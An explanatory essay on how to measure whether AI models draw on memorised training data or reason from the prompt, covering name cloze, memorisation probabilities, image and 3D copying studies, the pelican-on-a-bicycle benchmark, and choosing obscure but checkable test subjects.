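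Questions are better when the person writing them has the book to hand. *NovelQA* (Wang, Ning and colleagues, 2024) used this method for 2,305 questions about 89 novels, written by annotators who were mostly university students of English literature. It mainly tests how well models answer when the prompt contains the whole novel. The annotators chose novels they already knew, and 65 of the 89 are out of copyright, so the training data must cover many of them well. This raises the same doubt as the test on Harry Potter spells. Wang and colleagues also tested how much the models relied on the novel and how much on what they already knew.

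In the open-book test, an early 2024 version of GPT-4 got 47% right when it had to write its own answers and 72% when it could choose from four options. Human readers scored 90% and 97% on a sample of 100 questions. Options let a model guess, and they may also prompt an answer it couldn't otherwise have produced. A quiz should therefore use options only if the real test will.

The content of the questions matters too. When GPT-4 wrote its own answers, it got 64% right on questions that need information from only one place in the novel, but 38% on questions about small details. The gap would probably be wider in a closed-book quiz, because summaries and study guides describe the plot but leave out details such as the number of stairs. A quiz about the plot would then greatly overstate how well the model knows those details. If the real test is to build a house from a novel, the quiz should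 ask where the staircase is and which way the front door faces, rather than who marries whom.

A quiz can also understate what a model knows. The model may have stored a fact under another name, as with the pseudonyms in the last section, or know what a building looks like without being able to answer questions about it. Short quizzes are also imprecise. A model with a true success rate of 14% would get all 20 questions on a quiz wrong about one time in twenty, so a score of zero doesn't show that r is zero.

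### Name cloze

Name cloze tests how well a model knows a book's text, whereas a quiz can draw on anything written about the book. The standard study, by Chang and colleagues, used 571 books dating from 1749 to 2020, including classics, bestsellers, Pulitzer nominees, genre fiction, novels by Black authors, and English-language fiction from outside the United States and Britain. For each book, they used a program to find passages of 40 to 60 tokens that contain one character's name and no other names of any kind, and took 100 at random. They removed the name and asked GPT-4 and the older ChatGPT model, GPT-3.5, to supply it.

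In one passage, a narrator about to interview a man silently curses someone for not giving her a short biography of him. The passage is from *Fifty Shades of Grey*, and GPT-4 correctly gave the missing name, Kate. The passage contains no clue to the name, and one of the researchers scored 0% on the whole task without looking anything up. A program that always answered "Mary", the most common name, would have scored 0.6%. A model that scores much higher must be using something it learned in training.

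GPT-4 scored 98% on *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, 76% on the first Harry Potter book and 51% on *The Fellowship of the Ring*. It scored 28% on *The Silmarillion*, Tolkien's much less popular book of legends, and 22% on *Neuromancer*, which a forum user tried as an alternative to Tolkien. It averaged about 24% both on classics from before 1923 and on science fiction and fantasy, but only 3% on bestsellers and 2% on the novels by Black authors. Another fantasy novel is the natural replacement for Tolkien, but fantasy is one of the kinds of fiction on which GPT-4 scored highest.

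Chang and colleagues tested whether memorising a book helps a model with other tasks. They gave the models a 250-word passage from each book and asked what year it was written. GPT-4's answers were off by an average of 0.6 years for the tenth of the books it had memorised best, and by 14.5 years for the tenth it had memorised least. The figures for GPT-3.5 were 3.3 and 29.8 years. Style and vocabulary are unlikely to consistently date a book to within a year, so GPT-4 probably identified the books it had memorised best and reproduced their dates.

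The other task was to estimate how much time passes in the same passage. No encyclopaedia contains the answer, so the model has to read the passage. The correlation between GPT-4's estimates and human ones was 0.50 for the tenth of books it remembered best and 0.27 for the tenth it remembered least. However, each group has only about 57 books, and the 95% intervals overlap widely (0.25 to 0.72 and −0.02 to 0.59). When the researchers compared the top and bottom fifths instead, the correlations were almost the same, at 0.47 and 0.46. Memory clearly helped GPT-4 with a fact about the book, but the study doesn't show whether it helped with reading the passage, which is much closer to what Karpathy's model had to do.

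Chang and colleagues write that "Popular texts are likely not good barometers of model performance". They consider it risky to assume that a model which does well on *Alice*, *Harry Potter* or *Pride and Prejudice* will do as well on the much larger body of less-known literature. The results on publication dates strongly support this view.

The whole name cloze experiment cost only about $400 at 2023 prices, or 70 cents per book for both models together. But the tester needs a machine-readable text and enough passages that contain a single name, so the method can't be used on most buildings, machines and short stories.

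The scores are also hard to compare between books. In *Alice*, the missing name is presumably "Alice" most of the time, so a model that recognises the book can score very well without remembering the passage. *The Fellowship of the Ring* has a larger cast, so a score of 51% may reflect more detailed memory than a higher score on a book with one dominant character. Testers can check for this by counting how often the most common name is the right answer. If it is right in 60 passages out of 100, a model can score 60% just by recognising the book and giving that name every time.

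When GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 got a name wrong, they gave names typical of the books they remembered best much more often than names typical of the books they remembered least. The small models in the last section similarly kept citing the same well-known book. If a model fills gaps in an unfamiliar fantasy novel with Tolkien's characters, it may also put Tolkien's houses in the scene, so the tester should check for them.

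All these scores are from 2023, so a low one doesn't show what a model knows at the end of 2026. GPT-4 already scored 51% on *The Fellowship of the Ring*, compared with 20% for GPT-3.5, and the *Wings of Fire* quiz results suggest that current models know a great deal about books well outside the canon. Current models can also reason before they answer, so they might identify the book from a passage's setting and style and then choose a likely character. A tester should therefore run name cloze again on the model in question, with newly chosen passages, web search off, and the same amount of reasoning as in the real test.

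### The probability of a passage

If a model's weights are public, a tester can measure its memory of a text without asking it anything. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, did this for 200 books and 14 models. They took 100 tokens from a book, gave the model the first 50, and calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50:

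p = P(t51 | t1 … t50) × P(t52 | t1 … t51) × … × P(t100 | t1 … t99)

Each factor is the probability that the model assigns to the actual next token. Running the model once over the whole passage gives all 50 factors, so it doesn't have to generate any text. Since p is a product of 50 numbers below 1, it is tiny unless the model is nearly certain of almost every token. If every factor is 0.9, p is 0.9^50, or about 0.5%. The researchers counted a passage as memorised if p was at least 0.1%, which requires the factors to have a geometric mean of at least about 0.87.

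They then moved the window forward ten characters at a time, repeating the calculation until the end of the book, which takes about 27,000 windows for *The Great Gatsby*. The book's score is the share of its characters that fall within at least one memorised stretch of 50 tokens.

To check that a model couldn't reach the 0.1% threshold by luck, the researchers tried the method on books published in 2025, after the Llama models they tested had finished training. In one of these novels, excluding the copyright notice and well-known quotations, none of the roughly 62,000 windows reached even a trillionth of the threshold. The threshold is therefore very strict, and the scores are probably too low rather than too high.

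Most of the 200 books scored under 2%, even on the largest models, but a few scored extremely high. Llama 3.1 70B had memorised 96% of the first Harry Potter book, and the researchers could regenerate almost all of it from the opening words. The model had also memorised 80% of *The Fellowship of the Ring* and 69% of *The Hobbit*. It had even memorised 39% of *Tree and Leaf*, a minor Tolkien volume containing an essay on fairy stories and a short tale, compared with only 6% of *Twilight*, a huge bestseller. Choosing one of Tolkien's lesser-known books would therefore not have answered the objection to Karpathy's test.

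The next table compares GPT-4's name cloze scores, from Chang and colleagues, with the share of the same books that Llama 3.1 70B had memorised, from Cooper and colleagues.

| Book | Name cloze, GPT-4 | Share memorised, Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|
| *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 76% | 96% |
| *Nineteen Eighty-Four* | 57% | 81% |
| *The Fellowship of the Ring* | 51% | 80% |
| *Fifty Shades of Grey* | 49% | 3% |
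| *The Hunger Games* | 48% | 14% |
| *A Game of Thrones* | 27% | 39% |
| *Beloved* | 9% | 13% |

The measures agree about the most famous books and disagree about several others. Differences between the models must explain part of the disagreement. A model can also know who is in a scene without knowing the exact words, especially in a book with a small cast such as *Fifty Shades of Grey*, and then name cloze will give a much higher score.

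Models of similar size also differ a great deal. Llama 1 65B had memorised 19% of *The Fellowship of the Ring* and Llama 2 70B 18%, but Llama 3 70B had memorised 71%. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 72B had memorised 14%, and DeepSeek's first 67-billion-parameter model only 2%. Llama 3.1 8B, from the same generation as the model that had memorised 80%, had also memorised only 2%. These differences make it hard to use an open model as a stand-in for a commercial one whose weights are secret. A high score on the open model is a good reason to suspect that the commercial one has memorised the text too, but a low score is only weak evidence that it hasn't.

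A low score can understate memorisation even in the model that was tested. By the standard measure, which gives the model 50 tokens of context, Llama 3.1 70B had memorised about 12.5% of Toni Morrison's *Beloved*. With 800 tokens, the figure was nearly 80%. The measure also excludes continuations that are only slightly wrong. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from *The Great Gatsby*, in which an older Llama model had a 14.3% chance of continuing a passage exactly, a 14.8% chance of producing one slightly different version and a 6.7% chance of producing another. Its chance of getting the passage right or nearly right was therefore at least 35.8%. On a sample of Wikipedia text, counting near matches raised the share of passages that the open model OLMo 2 32B had memorised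 from 1.42% to 2.57%. Estimating such chances by having the model write continuations can take about 100,000 attempts per passage. The paper's method gives a lower limit with about as much computation as 20 attempts.

Errors in the other direction come from text that appears in many places. *Embraced*, a book of Christian devotions, scored 6% on Llama 3.1 70B, but it also scored 3% on Phi 4, a Microsoft model that did not train on whole copyrighted books. This is probably because the book quotes the Bible. Before drawing conclusions from a score of a few per cent, a tester should check which passages produced it.

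The 2025 study used 394 days of GPU time for more than 3,000 runs, or about three hours per run. That is manageable for one or two candidate books, but the tester also needs the hardware to run a large model and the skill to set it up. The result covers only the novel's wording, so a model trained on fifty summaries of a novel but never on the novel itself would score close to zero.

### Distance from a corpus

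A tester can measure how much a text differs from the corpus instead of testing what a model remembers. The easiest measure to compute is H, the mismatch in word proportions described in the last section, but it can't detect a new plot or an invented city.

A stricter measure is the share of a text's strings of, say, eight words that appear nowhere in an open corpus. With an index such as infini-gram, a short program can check every string in a chapter. If almost none of them are new, the corpus contains a copy of the chapter. A high share of new strings is nearly useless for judging whether a subject is unfamiliar, because people constantly write new eight-word strings, even about subjects as well covered as Napoleon.

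With access to a model's token probabilities, a tester can also calculate the text's perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ ln p_i)

Here N is the number of tokens and p_i is the probability that the model assigned to the i-th one. Perplexity is 1 divided by the geometric mean of these probabilities, so it is 1 when every token has probability 1 and rises as the text becomes harder to predict. The threshold of 0.1% over 50 tokens corresponds to a perplexity of about 1.15. In the 2025 novel that Llama was not trained on, even the most predictable window had a perplexity of about 2, excluding the copyright notice and the famous quotations.

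Outside such extreme cases, perplexity is difficult to interpret, because a text can be easy to predict without being in the corpus. A newly written rental contract will have a low perplexity because rental contracts are all alike. A useful comparison is a similar text that the model can't have seen, such as a book by the same author published after the model was trained. If the older book has a much lower perplexity, the model has probably learned something specific to it. Companies don't always release the token probabilities needed to calculate perplexity. Chang and colleagues used name cloze partly because OpenAI did not provide these probabilities at the time.

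All three measures apply to a text, but a tester usually wants to measure knowledge of a subject. An unpublished essay about Bag End would look new by all three, even though the model could already describe the house in detail.

### Screening two novels

Suppose a tester wants to know whether a model can work out the layout of a building from a description in a novel. The tester is choosing between *The Fellowship of the Ring* and *Requiem for the Sun*, a 2002 fantasy novel by Elizabeth Haydon. The memorisation scores below are real, but the results of the search, the name cloze test and the quiz are invented.

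The tester first looks up each novel in a search engine. *The Fellowship of the Ring* has study guides, a film and a lot of fan art. That would normally be enough to reject it, but the tester keeps it for comparison. For *Requiem for the Sun*, the tester finds reviews, a few plot summaries and some fan wiki pages, but no pictures of the buildings.

Cooper and colleagues report that Llama 3.1 70B had memorised 80% of *The Fellowship of the Ring* but only 0.14% of *Requiem for the Sun*. None of the 14 models had memorised more than 0.22% of the latter. The Llama models trained on Books3, which contains both novels, so Llama's training data included *Requiem for the Sun* even though the model memorised almost none of its wording. These scores alone are not enough to call the book obscure.

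The *Wings of Fire* result is a reason to continue testing. The tester runs name cloze on the model under test, and it gets 85 names out of 100 right for *The Fellowship of the Ring* and 6 for *Requiem for the Sun*. Guessing would get about one right, so the model seems to know something about the second book too. The tester therefore writes a closed-book quiz for each novel, with 20 questions about the plot and 20 about the buildings. The model answers 20 plot questions and 15 building questions correctly for *The Fellowship of the Ring*, but only 9 plot questions and 1 building question for *Requiem for the Sun*.

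These scores are estimates of r, so we can use them in the formula from the last section to calculate how strongly a right answer indicates skill. As before, suppose a skilled model can work out 80% of the answers it doesn't already know, and an unskilled one can work out none. For the buildings in *The Fellowship of the Ring*, r is 0.75, so a skilled model is right 95% of the time and an unskilled one 75%. The ratio is 0.95 / 0.75, or about 1.3, which makes a right answer very weak evidence of skill. For the plot of *Requiem for the Sun*, r is 0.45 and the ratio is about 2, while for its buildings, r is 0.05 and the ratio is about 16.

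*Requiem for the Sun* is therefore a reasonable choice for this test and a poor one for testing whether the model can follow a plot. A single score for the whole book, 10 out of 40, would have hidden this difference. But one right answer out of 20 gives only a rough estimate of r for the buildings. The true value could be a little over 20%, which would make the ratio only about 4. Before relying on the book, the tester should write more questions about its buildings. The tester should also rerun the quiz whenever the company releases a new version of the model.

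## Telling remembered appearance from construction in drawings and 3D scenes

A drawing or 3D scene mixes remembered details with constructed ones. In a drawing of a pelican riding a bicycle, the beak may look right because the corpus contains thousands of pelicans, while the feet may miss the pedals because the model had to work out where to put them. A single value of r (the chance of a right answer without reasoning) can't describe such a picture, so the tester has to judge its details separately.

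### How a model can know what something looks like

Many informal drawing tests involve writing an SVG, a text file that describes a picture as a list of shapes. A bicycle wheel might be one line of code that gives a circle's centre, radius and colour. A three.js scene adds a third coordinate and movement. In both cases the model needs information about what the object looks like and has to turn it into numbers.

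Some of this knowledge can come from written descriptions. In February 2026, Willison gave Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro his usual short prompt for a pelican on a bicycle and got a white cartoon bird in a baseball cap and scarf (*Gemini 3.1 Pro*, 2026). A more detailed prompt produced a brown pelican with a dark maroon head, and a comment in the code labelled the neck colours as breeding plumage, with a chestnut nape and a white and yellow front. A field guide contains the same information in words, so the model could have chosen those colours without training on any pictures of the bird.

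Models can also learn what things look like from existing code. If a file contains two equal circles with the comment "wheels", a model can learn the proportions of a bicycle in the format it will later write. Models that also train on images can learn from pictures and their captions, although captions are unreliable. *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues, 2024) checked five large collections of captioned images for some 4,000 concepts, mostly everyday objects. In 5% to 36% of the pairs, depending on the collection, the picture and its caption had none of these concepts in common. A model that can view images may also use its memory of pictures when it looks at a screenshot of its own scene and decides what to fix.

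A tester can rarely tell from the finished drawing which of these sources a detail came from. For most tests this doesn't matter, because the tester only needs to know whether it came from the prompt.

### How many pictures a model needs

The direct way to find out how many pictures of a person an image generator needs to draw a recognisable likeness would be to train a series of generators, each with a few more pictures of that person. In *How Many Van Goghs Does It Take to Van Gogh?*, Verma, Rassin and colleagues (2024) estimate that this would cost about $10 million for one subject with 100,000 available pictures. They instead used existing versions of Stable Diffusion, an image generator with public training data, and compared subjects that appear in the data at different rates.

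The researchers chose 400 celebrities, 400 politicians and two sets of 400 art styles. For each one, they estimated the number of training images, generated 1,000 new images, and measured the average similarity between the new images and the real ones. They then ordered the subjects by image count and used a standard statistical program to find where the similarity scores jump, a point they call the imitation threshold.

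| Subjects | Stable Diffusion 1.1 and 1.5 | Stable Diffusion 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Celebrities | 364 images | 527 images |
| Politicians | 234 | 369 |
| Classical art styles | 112 | 185 |
| Modern art styles | 198 | 241 |

(The paper's abstract gives a range of 200 to 600, slightly different from these figures.) Fifteen people also rated generated pictures of 40 celebrities, and their judgements of who was recognisable agreed with the threshold in 82.5% of cases.

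The actress Thandiwe Newton was one exception. The model drew a fairly good likeness of her even though only 172 images were under that name, well below the threshold, but another 12,177 were under Thandie Newton. Cacee Cobb was the opposite exception. She had 706 images, but the model drew her badly, perhaps because she is alone in only six of them. Anyone counting pictures of a building should therefore search under all its names and give more weight to pictures that show it clearly and by itself.

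The thresholds rest on the assumption that everyone in a set is equally easy to learn, so that any two politicians with 300 images each are interchangeable. There may also be no sharp threshold. Udandarao and colleagues studied 34 models, 24 of which generate images, and found that performance rose linearly with the logarithm of a concept's frequency, as it did for the trivia questions. The trend survived when they removed from one training set the 50 million images most similar to the test images. The two results may be compatible, because recognising a particular face is a stricter requirement than their measures, and averaging over many concepts would smooth out individual jumps. But a program designed to detect a jump will tend to find one in a steep slope too. I would treat a few hundred images as the region where imitation becomes likely, not as a limit below which a subject is safe.

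Udandarao and colleagues also built a test from 290 of the rarest concepts in their data, such as eggnog, the wormsnake and the tropical kingbird. Forty models that match pictures to text scored up to 20 percentage points lower on it than on ImageNet, a standard image set covering 1,000 kinds of object. The gap was smaller for the more capable models, so it may have shrunk since 2024.

None of these models writes three.js, and nobody has measured an imitation threshold for one that does, so the results are only a rough guide. Bag End must appear in far more than a few hundred pictures, so a current model has very probably learned what it looks like. A building with ten pictures online is a much better test subject, unless somebody has also described it at length.

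### Copying by 3D generators

Some programs generate 3D shapes directly, without writing code. Pu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Memorization in 3D Shape Generation*, measured how often they copy. The difficulty is that a new chair will resemble some chair in the training data even if the generator copied nothing. The researchers therefore set aside real shapes that the generator had not trained on, and asked whether the generated shapes were closer to the training data than these were. They measured closeness by comparing silhouettes from ten directions. Their score is

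z = (U − mn/2) / √(mn(m + n + 1)/12)

Here m is the number of generated shapes and n the number of real shapes set aside. Each generated shape is paired with each of these real shapes, and U is the number of pairs in which the generated shape is farther from its nearest training shape than the real shape is from its own. With 100 of each, there are 10,000 pairs and the denominator is about 409. Without copying, U should be about 5,000.

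An older generator trained only on chairs scored −7.02 (U ≈ 2,130). Its chairs were farther from the training data in only 21% of pairs, and many were near-exact copies. Recent generators, tested against their whole training sets, scored between −2.19 and 1.07, which indicates little copying. A high score is harder to interpret, because a badly malformed chair is also far from every real one.

The amount of training data explains part of the difference. According to the supplement to *Memorization in 3D Shape Generation*, one generator scored −44 after training on 1,000 shapes and −3 after training on 50,000. These scores use 2,500 shapes of each kind, so they can't be compared with the ones above. Larger generators copied more than smaller ones trained on the same shapes.

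The finding most relevant to a literary test is that copying increased with the amount of detail in the prompt. Pu and colleagues described the same objects in phrases averaging 2 words, sentences averaging 10 and paragraphs averaging 55, and trained a generator on each set of descriptions. They suggest that copying increased because a detailed description fits so few training objects that the generator can associate it with one of them. The prompts were captions from the training data, and a tester who pastes in a paragraph of Tolkien is likewise using words that the model has almost certainly trained on.

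The researchers also trained one generator on 50,000 shapes and another on a single picture of each. When given a caption from the training data, the image generator produced output closest to that caption's original picture 68% of the time. The shape generator's output was closest to the original shape 46% of the time. The two figures rely on different measures of similarity, and a single picture may be easier to store because it contains less information than a shape. The results fit the defence of Karpathy's test, that a model may remember how Bag End looks from the front and still have to construct it in three dimensions. But they are only suggestive, because these generators are small and work quite differently from Opus 5.

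### The pelican on a bicycle

Willison began asking models for SVG drawings of pelicans on bicycles in October 2024. He chose the subject because he likes pelicans and was fairly sure that no SVG files of pelicans on bicycles existed for a model to have trained on (Willison, 2024, *Pelicans on a bicycle*). Training data covers pelicans and bicycles well, so a model can remember what each looks like, but it has to construct how they fit together, with the bird on the saddle, a foot on each pedal and one leg on either side of the frame. Early attempts were dreadful. He described one as two circles joined by a triangle, with a beak like a yellow banana.

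As the test became famous, people began to suspect AI companies of training for it. Willison (2025), in *What happens if AI labs train for pelicans riding bicycles?*, answered that companies that did so would get caught. If a model drew an excellent pelican on a bicycle, he would ask it for other creatures on other vehicles, and much worse results would expose the special training. He also quoted OpenAI employee Aidan McLaughlin, who denied that the company tunes its models for SVG art.

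One forum user believes that this check has already caught some models. The user posted a barely recognisable sloth on a skateboard, drawn by a small Qwen model that had drawn a good pelican. That is the right kind of comparison, but one drawing of each proves little, because the sloth may be harder to draw or the model may have had an unlucky run.

Willison's argument also has a gap, because a company could train on many animals and many vehicles. Google seems the most likely to have done so. When it released Gemini 3.1 Pro, its executive Jeff Dean posted a video with a pelican on a bicycle, a frog on a penny-farthing, a giraffe in a tiny car and a turtle on a skateboard. Willison (2026), in *pelican-riding-a-bicycle*, calls Google the only lab whose staff he knows to have worked on SVG specifically. Such training may really make a model better at drawing in SVG, and its pelicans would be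 fair evidence of that skill but weaker evidence of its other abilities. *Kimi K3, and what we can still learn from the pelican benchmark* (Willison, July 2026) judged that the link between good pelicans and good models had mostly gone. GLM-5.2 was drawing better pelicans than GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5, which Willison considers stronger models.

### Castillo's grid

In *Are AI labs pelicanmaxxing?*, Castillo (2026) describes running the check systematically in July 2026. He combined eight animals (pelican, flamingo, heron, otter, raccoon, antelope, whale and cat) with six vehicles (bicycle, unicycle, skateboard, scooter, plane and boat). Seven models from seven companies drew each of the 48 combinations three times, which made 1,008 drawings and cost about $80. Another model, GPT-5.6 Luna, scored the animal, the vehicle and the coherence of the action from 1 to 5, and Castillo averaged the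 three scores. Willison (2026), who had only spot-checked other combinations at random, called the work excellent.

Pelicans ranked sixth of the eight animals, bicycles fifth of the six vehicles, and pelicans on bicycles 42nd of the 48 combinations. These low ranks don't rule out that a company trained specially on pelicans and bicycles, because a bicycle is harder to draw than a skateboard. The judge found a part missing or disconnected in two thirds of the bicycle drawings.

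Castillo therefore used a regression, a calculation that splits each score into parts:

score = difficulty of the combination + lab's general level + lab's pelican boost + lab's bicycle boost + lab's extra boost for pelicans on bicycles + chance

Suppose drawings of pelicans on bicycles average 3.5 across all the labs. One lab's drawings usually score 0.2 above average, and its pelicans and its bicycles each score a further 0.1 above that. We would expect its pelicans on bicycles to score 3.5 + 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 3.9. If they score 4.4, the lab's general skill and its skill at drawing pelicans and bicycles can't explain the extra 0.5, which is what special training should produce.

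In the real data, the pelican boosts ranged from −0.11 to +0.14, and none was distinguishable from chance. The largest extra boost for the exact combination was +0.35, for GLM-5.2, which was not distinguishable from chance either (p = 0.12). Only one of the 21 estimates, Gemini 3.5 Flash's boost of 0.27 on bicycles, passed the usual 5% test, and we would expect about one to pass by chance.

This is decent evidence against a large special boost at any one lab, but it can't exclude a modest one. The estimates had margins of error averaging about 0.6 points either way, on a scale spanning only four points, and each lab's figure for the exact combination is based on only three drawings. All the scores come from one AI judge, and Castillo didn't check whether it would give the same drawing the same score twice. The judge belongs to the same family as one of the models tested, but this matters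 less than it might seem, because a judge that favours a lab's style would raise that lab's scores on every combination.

As Castillo points out, the design can't detect training on SVG drawings in general, which would improve a lab's whole grid. It also can't detect training on pelicans if all seven labs had done it to the same extent, because the regression measures each lab against the average of the seven, and the shared improvement would make the combination look easy. The 42nd place is only weak evidence against such shared training, for the reason given above.

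Castillo also looked for signs of a memorised picture. All 21 pelicans on bicycles faced right, the only combination for which this was true. However, 81% of all the bicycle drawings and 78% of all the pelicans also faced right. A forum user suggested, plausibly, that people photograph bicycles from the right because the chain is on that side. The direction would then be remembered from pictures of bicycles rather than from earlier drawings of pelicans.

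Props are similarly hard to interpret. Willison (2026), in *163 posts tagged "pelican-riding-a-bicycle"*, describes November drawings in which Gemini 4 Carbon added a sailor cap and a basket at all three reasoning levels, though the prompt asks for neither. These props could come from other people's pelican drawings, which are now widespread on the web. But Castillo found a sun in every drawing of a flamingo on a boat and a scarf on 38% of the otters on planes, and nobody suspects the labs of training on those subjects. A recurring detail shows that the model tends to add it, but a tester needs comparison drawings like these to show where that tendency came from.

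### Auditing a scene detail by detail

A tester can check a scene based on a story in more detail than a drawing of a pelican, by comparing the scene with the text. This takes some patience but requires only the scene and the exact text in the prompt.

The tester first lists every visible detail, before considering where any of them came from. "A house" is too coarse an entry, so the tester lists the door, its shape, its colour, the windows and the roof separately. The tester then marks each detail as stated in the text, implied by it, or found only in other depictions. For the last mark, the tester should be able to name the depiction, such as a film still, an illustration or another book by the same author. Some details will fit none of these marks and belong in a separate list of things the model made up or added by default.

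"Implied" is the easiest mark to misuse, since someone who has seen the films will feel that Tolkien's words imply a round door. One remedy is to have a few people who don't know the story read the text and sketch the scene. If they draw a detail too, the text probably implies it. Like the real shapes that Pu and colleagues set aside, their sketches provide a baseline for how much a scene would resemble the famous version without any copying. Finding people who know nothing about hobbits is hard, which is another disadvantage of using Tolkien. Two people should also mark the list independently and compare their marks.

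The next table applies the method to Karpathy's hobbit scene. The details come from viewers' comments, so the list is far from complete and the counts are only illustrative.

| Detail in the scene | Mark | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Bilbo | Stated | The opening names him |
| A house | Implied | The opening connects him with Bag End, presumably his home |
| Windows | Implied | Most houses have them |
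| Turf dome | Only in other depictions | *The Hobbit* and the films have a home inside a hill |
| Bilbo vanishing and reappearing | Stated, if the prompt included the second paragraph | That paragraph mentions a disappearance and a return |
| A ring | Only in other depictions | It comes later in the story |
| Fluttering cubes, perhaps bees or butterflies | None of the three | Probably decoration for a garden |

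Two of the seven details are found only in other depictions, or three if the prompt stopped after the first paragraph. Suppose a full inventory, which would be much longer, had 40 entries, with 8 stated, 15 implied, 11 found only in other depictions and 6 that fit nowhere (these numbers are also invented). The model would have taken at least 11 details, just over a quarter, from outside the prompt. The true number could be higher, because a model can also remember a detail that happens to be in the text. If the prompt had described a round door, a round door in the scene would be marked "stated" even if the model had copied it from the films.

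For an obscure story, the count will be low almost automatically because few other depictions exist. The tester should then count details borrowed from famous works of the same kind. For example, a round door in a hillside is suspicious if the fantasy story being depicted doesn't mention one.

The marks record where the look of a detail came from, but not whether the model put it in the right place. The tester needs another column to record whether each object touches what it should, has a sensible size and faces the right way. The floating windows in Karpathy's scene would fail this check. The best evidence of construction is a detail that the text states, no other depiction contains, and the model puts in the right place. Karpathy's paragraph could hardly produce such a detail because it describes so little that is visible.

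### Changing one described feature

When the text and the famous depictions agree, the audit can't tell whether a model is reading or remembering. The tester can make them disagree by changing one feature in the text. (Changing a whole text takes more work and has its own problems.) The opening of *The Lord of the Rings* doesn't describe the house, so it has no such feature to change, but the tester could make the round front door at the start of *The Hobbit* six-sided.

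A rectangular door would be a worse choice, because a model that ignored the text and drew an ordinary door would appear to have read it. If the text describes a six-sided door, a six-sided door in the drawing suggests that the model followed the text, a round one that it relied on memory, and a rectangular one that it fell back on what doors usually look like. The tester should also change any later phrase that depends on the shape, such as a comparison with a porthole, so that the prompt doesn't contradict itself.

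The test needs several runs and two comparisons. The first comparison uses the unedited text, which shows what the model does when text and memory agree. The second keeps the six-sided door but uses invented names for Bilbo and everything else connected with Tolkien, which shows whether the model can draw such a door at all. Suppose the model draws a round door in all ten runs with the original text. With the edited text, it draws a six-sided door in four runs and a round one in six. With invented names, it draws a six-sided door in nine runs out of ten. The model can clearly draw a six-sided door, so the most likely explanation for the six round ones is that the famous names led it to draw the house it remembered.

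Even a gap this large, four out of ten against nine out of ten, would arise by chance about 6% of the time if the names made no difference, so twenty or thirty runs of each version would be safer. At Karpathy's price of about $10 a scene, 30 runs of each of the three versions would cost about $900, so it makes sense to ask for a still picture of the front of the house instead of an animated world.

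A model that passes has followed the text on one feature, but it may still have taken the windows, the garden and the hill from the films, so the tester should repeat the audit on the edited scene. Changing a single word in a famous sentence is a harsh test, judging by the experiments with false capitals. If the model draws a round door, the tester can add a sentence about the door's six corners and try again. A model that then draws the door correctly can follow the description, but needs more than one changed word to override what it remembers.

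## Choosing a real subject that is little covered but can be checked

If a tester changes the door in *The Hobbit*, the training data still covers the rest of the book, so it may be better to start with a subject that has little coverage. Many such subjects exist, but it is hard to find one for which somebody can check the model's answers.

### What the subject needs

A good subject has to meet five requirements. The first is low coverage, shown by a measurement such as a closed-book quiz and not just by the tester's impression. The second is reference material detailed enough to settle every answer. If a novel mentions a staircase without saying where it is, nobody can mark the model's placement of it right or wrong.

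The check has to work for a judge who has never heard of the subject, so it needs something like an answer key, a floor plan or a program that runs the model's code. The task should also be about as difficult as the same task on a well-covered subject. If a model scores 90% on a famous novel and 60% on an unknown one, the unknown one may just have a more complicated plot. The tester also needs legal access to the material and a model that will process it.

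The first two requirements conflict, because people who record a subject usually publish what they record. A house with measured plans, photographs and a written history probably has a web page with all three, and the next training corpus may well include that page. A house with no records has hardly any coverage, but nobody can check a drawing of it. The tester therefore needs answers that are not in the corpus. They may be in people's memories, on unscanned paper or in a record newer than the model, or a computer may be able to calculate them on demand. Researchers have tried all of these approaches.

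### New novels

People who have just read a new novel know things about it that nobody has written down. For *One Thousand and One Pairs*, Karpinska, Thai and colleagues (2024) hired 18 such readers and recruited five volunteers to write pairs of claims about books they had read. Each pair has a true claim and a false one about the same event or character. For example, one claim might be that two sisters sell their house to pay a debt, and the other that they sell it because of a flood. The test, NoCha, has 1,001 pairs about 67 books, 63 of them published in 2023 or 2024 and four of them classics. The model gets the whole novel, about 127,000 tokens on average, with one claim at a time, and decides whether the claim is true.

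A model gets credit only if it judges both claims in a pair correctly. A model that always answered "true" would judge half the claims correctly but score zero, and random guessing would score 25%. The best of the 2024 models, GPT-4o, scored 55.8%. If its errors on the two claims were independent, it would have judged about 75% of individual claims correctly, since 0.75² is about 0.56.

The readers' answers are reliable. Other readers labelled 152 claims about six of the books and agreed with the original labels on 148. The whole dataset cost $3,330. Readers charged $3 to $5 per pair and wrote six to ten pairs an hour, so a tester could get 50 pairs about one novel in a day for $150 to $250. These prices don't include reading time, so the tester would need to find someone who has already read the novel.

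Difficulty is harder to control. Karpinska and colleagues had readers classify 121 pairs by how much of the book a person needs to judge them. The whole book was needed for 48% of the pairs, and models scored 42% on these on average. Only 12% could be judged from one or two sentences, and models averaged 60% on those. Models also did substantially worse on speculative fiction with a lot of world-building. If a new fantasy novel replaces Tolkien as the test subject, a low score may therefore mean that the invented world is hard to follow, regardless of coverage.

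A new novel also becomes a worse test subject as newer models come out. Of the 63 recent books, 33 came out in 2023, so even some of the models in the study may have trained on reviews of them. A model released at the end of 2026 has probably trained on material about most of the 63. A new book can also be the fifth in a famous series, so the training data may already cover its characters and places. The tester should check the publication date against the end of the model's training data and still run a closed-book quiz.

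Copyright causes two further problems. Google's Gemini models refused to answer in about 48% of cases, probably because the books were in copyright. The researchers keep most of the dataset private, partly because of copyright and partly to stop companies from training on it, so outsiders can examine only a sample based on classics.

### Random draws from a catalogue

A tester who needs books that anyone may copy has to use older ones, but can avoid the famous ones by drawing titles at random. Hamilton, Hicke and colleagues (2025), in *Too Long, Didn't Model*, started from 6,219 works of fiction in English in Project Gutenberg, a free online library of out-of-copyright books. They drew books at random, keeping only those that had clearly marked chapters and seemed to follow a single story, until they had 40, ten in each of four length ranges. If 200 of the 6,219 books were famous, we would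 expect a random draw of 40 to include only one or two of them, whereas a person choosing 40 old novels from memory would pick almost only famous ones.

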